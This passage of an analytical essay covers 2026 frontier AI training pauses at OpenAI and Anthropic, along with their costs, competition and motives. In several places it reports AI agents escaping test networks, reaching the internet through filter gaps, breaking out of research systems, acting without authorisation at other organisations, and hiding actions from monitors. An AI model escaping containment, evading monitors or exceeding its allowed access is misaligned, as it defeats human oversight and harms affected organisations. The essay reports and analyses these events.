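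Anthropic had similar trouble. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had escaped from badly configured test networks and reached real systems (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers, roughly 3% of its staff, to security and reliability. It was the second of the leading companies to disclose a training pause (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

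The incident behind OpenAI's September pause was less serious than the one in July. On September 20 an agent in training was supposed to identify a person by searching an offline copy of the web. Its search tool returned useless results, so it tried to reach outside search engines, failed, and eventually got to a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network filters. OpenAI's monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes.

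OpenAI abandoned that training run for good, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It then paused nearly all other work involving its most capable models, because it had assumed in its safety argument that such a model could not reach the internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI's broader response to the smaller incident suggests that it had become more cautious over the summer.

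| What the company stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks in the summer | Other research and training, and products for customers |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic: some training of unreleased models, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks in the summer | Claude, for customers |
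| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | At most 11 days, until October 1 | ChatGPT and the service for developers |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently for good, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol |

OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI soon released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is more dangerous by the company's own scale. It is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI added monitoring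 and stricter filters.

Meta also delayed a model because of safety and security concerns, Mark Zuckerberg said, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so the example suited his argument.

### Who decided that it was safe to resume

Before it restarted training on October 1, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

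Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. On October 22 the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported findings from a pilot review earlier in the year, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

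OpenAI has also promised that if going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will respond "appropriately", which may include slowing or stopping. OpenAI decides what is unacceptable and what is appropriate, so the promise depends on its judgement at the time.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. It does estimate that ongoing monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use when they run.

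OpenAI's two-week pause and its September pause add up to at most 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, a competitor that kept progressing while all of OpenAI's progress stopped for those 25 days would gain about 15% on OpenAI by that measure. If it doubled every month, the gain would be nearly 80%. A pause as short as those in 2026 could therefore put a company much further behind once AI does most of the research.

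It is hard to estimate how much time OpenAI actually lost. Twenty-five days is too high because much of its work continued, but its largest training run was on hold for more than two weeks. As late as September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

There is little sign that pausing drove customers away. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in the third quarter, and OpenAI disclosed more stoppages, but Anthropic was the one whose growth slowed. thezvi blames the slowdown on unpopular versions of Anthropic's Opus model, restrictions on customers' data, the appeal of GPT-6 Astra and perhaps a seasonal dip, but not on the pause. By Menlo's estimate, OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on direct access to models was slightly higher in September than in 2025.

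OpenAI did not lose its place among the leaders either. By late October, thezvi thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, but expected GPT-6.2 Astra to challenge it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* later reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, though this is a company's claim about its own product. A training pause delays models that customers would have seen months later, so some of the competitive harm may not have appeared by November.

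Not pausing would also have had disadvantages. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, International Business Times reports. He proposed outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, common safety standards, and international coordination on the pace of progress.

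His competitors mostly agreed, at least in public, except for Zuckerberg. Sam Altman said OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms, and suggested it might postpone its own share sale to concentrate on safety. Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right."

Accepting evaluators slows a company much less than limiting progress would. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept evaluators on its own but will not slow the frontier unless the whole industry does. The February policy set the same condition. thezvi also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic may have done this to sell shares, but investors who bought them on that basis could complain if it paused alone for a long time.

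International Business Times reports that Anthropic's published timeline still puts recursive self-improvement in early 2027. If Amodei believes that forecast, he was asking the industry to slow down only months before he expected the research to speed up sharply.

The companies kept releasing new products. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on October 7, the same day OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface. These releases are weak evidence of bad faith, because a company can sell cheaper models and better interfaces while it trains its most dangerous models more slowly.

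On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It includes something like Amodei's evaluators but doesn't limit the pace of progress, so it would not slow the race in Gan's model. The lack of a limit is probably also why Zuckerberg could sign it.

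### Whether the companies can afford to wait

OpenAI's leaders acted in September as if the company could survive losing a few weeks. They stopped training their best models, and Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 during the pause. They then gave up a flagship model that was almost ready to sell. They could not have been waiting for Anthropic to match them in the summer, because OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause before Anthropic disclosed its own. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future.

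However, a company that fears losing could also have made these pauses, because they were so short. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that cares only about profit will slow down for a while if the danger is high enough, even when its competitors don't.

OpenAI was also protecting itself. Its agents had broken into its own research systems, so continuing as before would have endangered its models and secrets as well as other people's computers. It later had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might sue or complain to a regulator. Soviet leaders were much more careful about dangers to the state than dangers to villagers. The pauses of 2026 can't show whether AI companies are different, because the same accidents threatened both the companies and the public.

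Anthropic's written commitments fit the logic of a race better than its behaviour does. In February it said that it would not bind itself to wait for careless competitors, and in the autumn it told investors much the same. But in the summer it paused without being obliged to. It did so after its own models had caused damage, and a company might well stop after an accident but still refuse to stop for a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

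### Whether they want rules that protect them

Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, alleges that the AI companies want rules that protect their own position. International Business Times reports that other critics called the response to Amodei's essay a cartel.

The charge is plausible because large companies can more easily afford compliance. If evaluators and auditors cost every frontier company $500 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 1% of its annualized revenue as of late 2026, while a competitor with $1 billion in revenue would pay half. An agreed limit on the pace of progress could also keep companies that are behind from catching up. Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, opposed a common slowdown, which would make sense if he thought it favoured the leaders. But Musk supported Amodei even though his company was further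 behind than Zuckerberg's.

Other evidence counts against Eisman's explanation. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies oversee frontier developers, but also that they spare smaller developers "from unnecessary compliance burden". The cost of monitoring grows with a company's use of computing power, so it doesn't favour large companies as a fixed fee would. The pauses also restrained only the companies that paused, whereas a company that wanted only protection from newcomers would lobby for rules and keep training.

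Executives may also have more than one motive. Amodei could sincerely fear an accident and notice that the remedy would be good for Anthropic.

### What would tell these explanations apart

The best test would be a much longer pause than any company has made so far. If OpenAI or Anthropic paused for six months while a competitor took the lead and won over its customers, it would be hard to argue that its executives thought the company had to be first to survive. If it restarted early because the competitor had released something better, that would support the racing explanation.

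Internal records would help even without a longer pause, because they could show whether executives expected the summer's pauses to lose them customers, whether they knew what their competitors were doing, and whether the safety staff or the sales staff chose the date for resuming. Embedded evaluators might be able to report some of this, if their contracts allow it.

A different test of Eisman's charge would be to offer the companies a rule that binds only them, such as a limit on the largest training runs that exempts every smaller developer, and see whether they support it and accept it before newcomers have to. If they supported only licences and audits that applied to everyone, his explanation would look much stronger.
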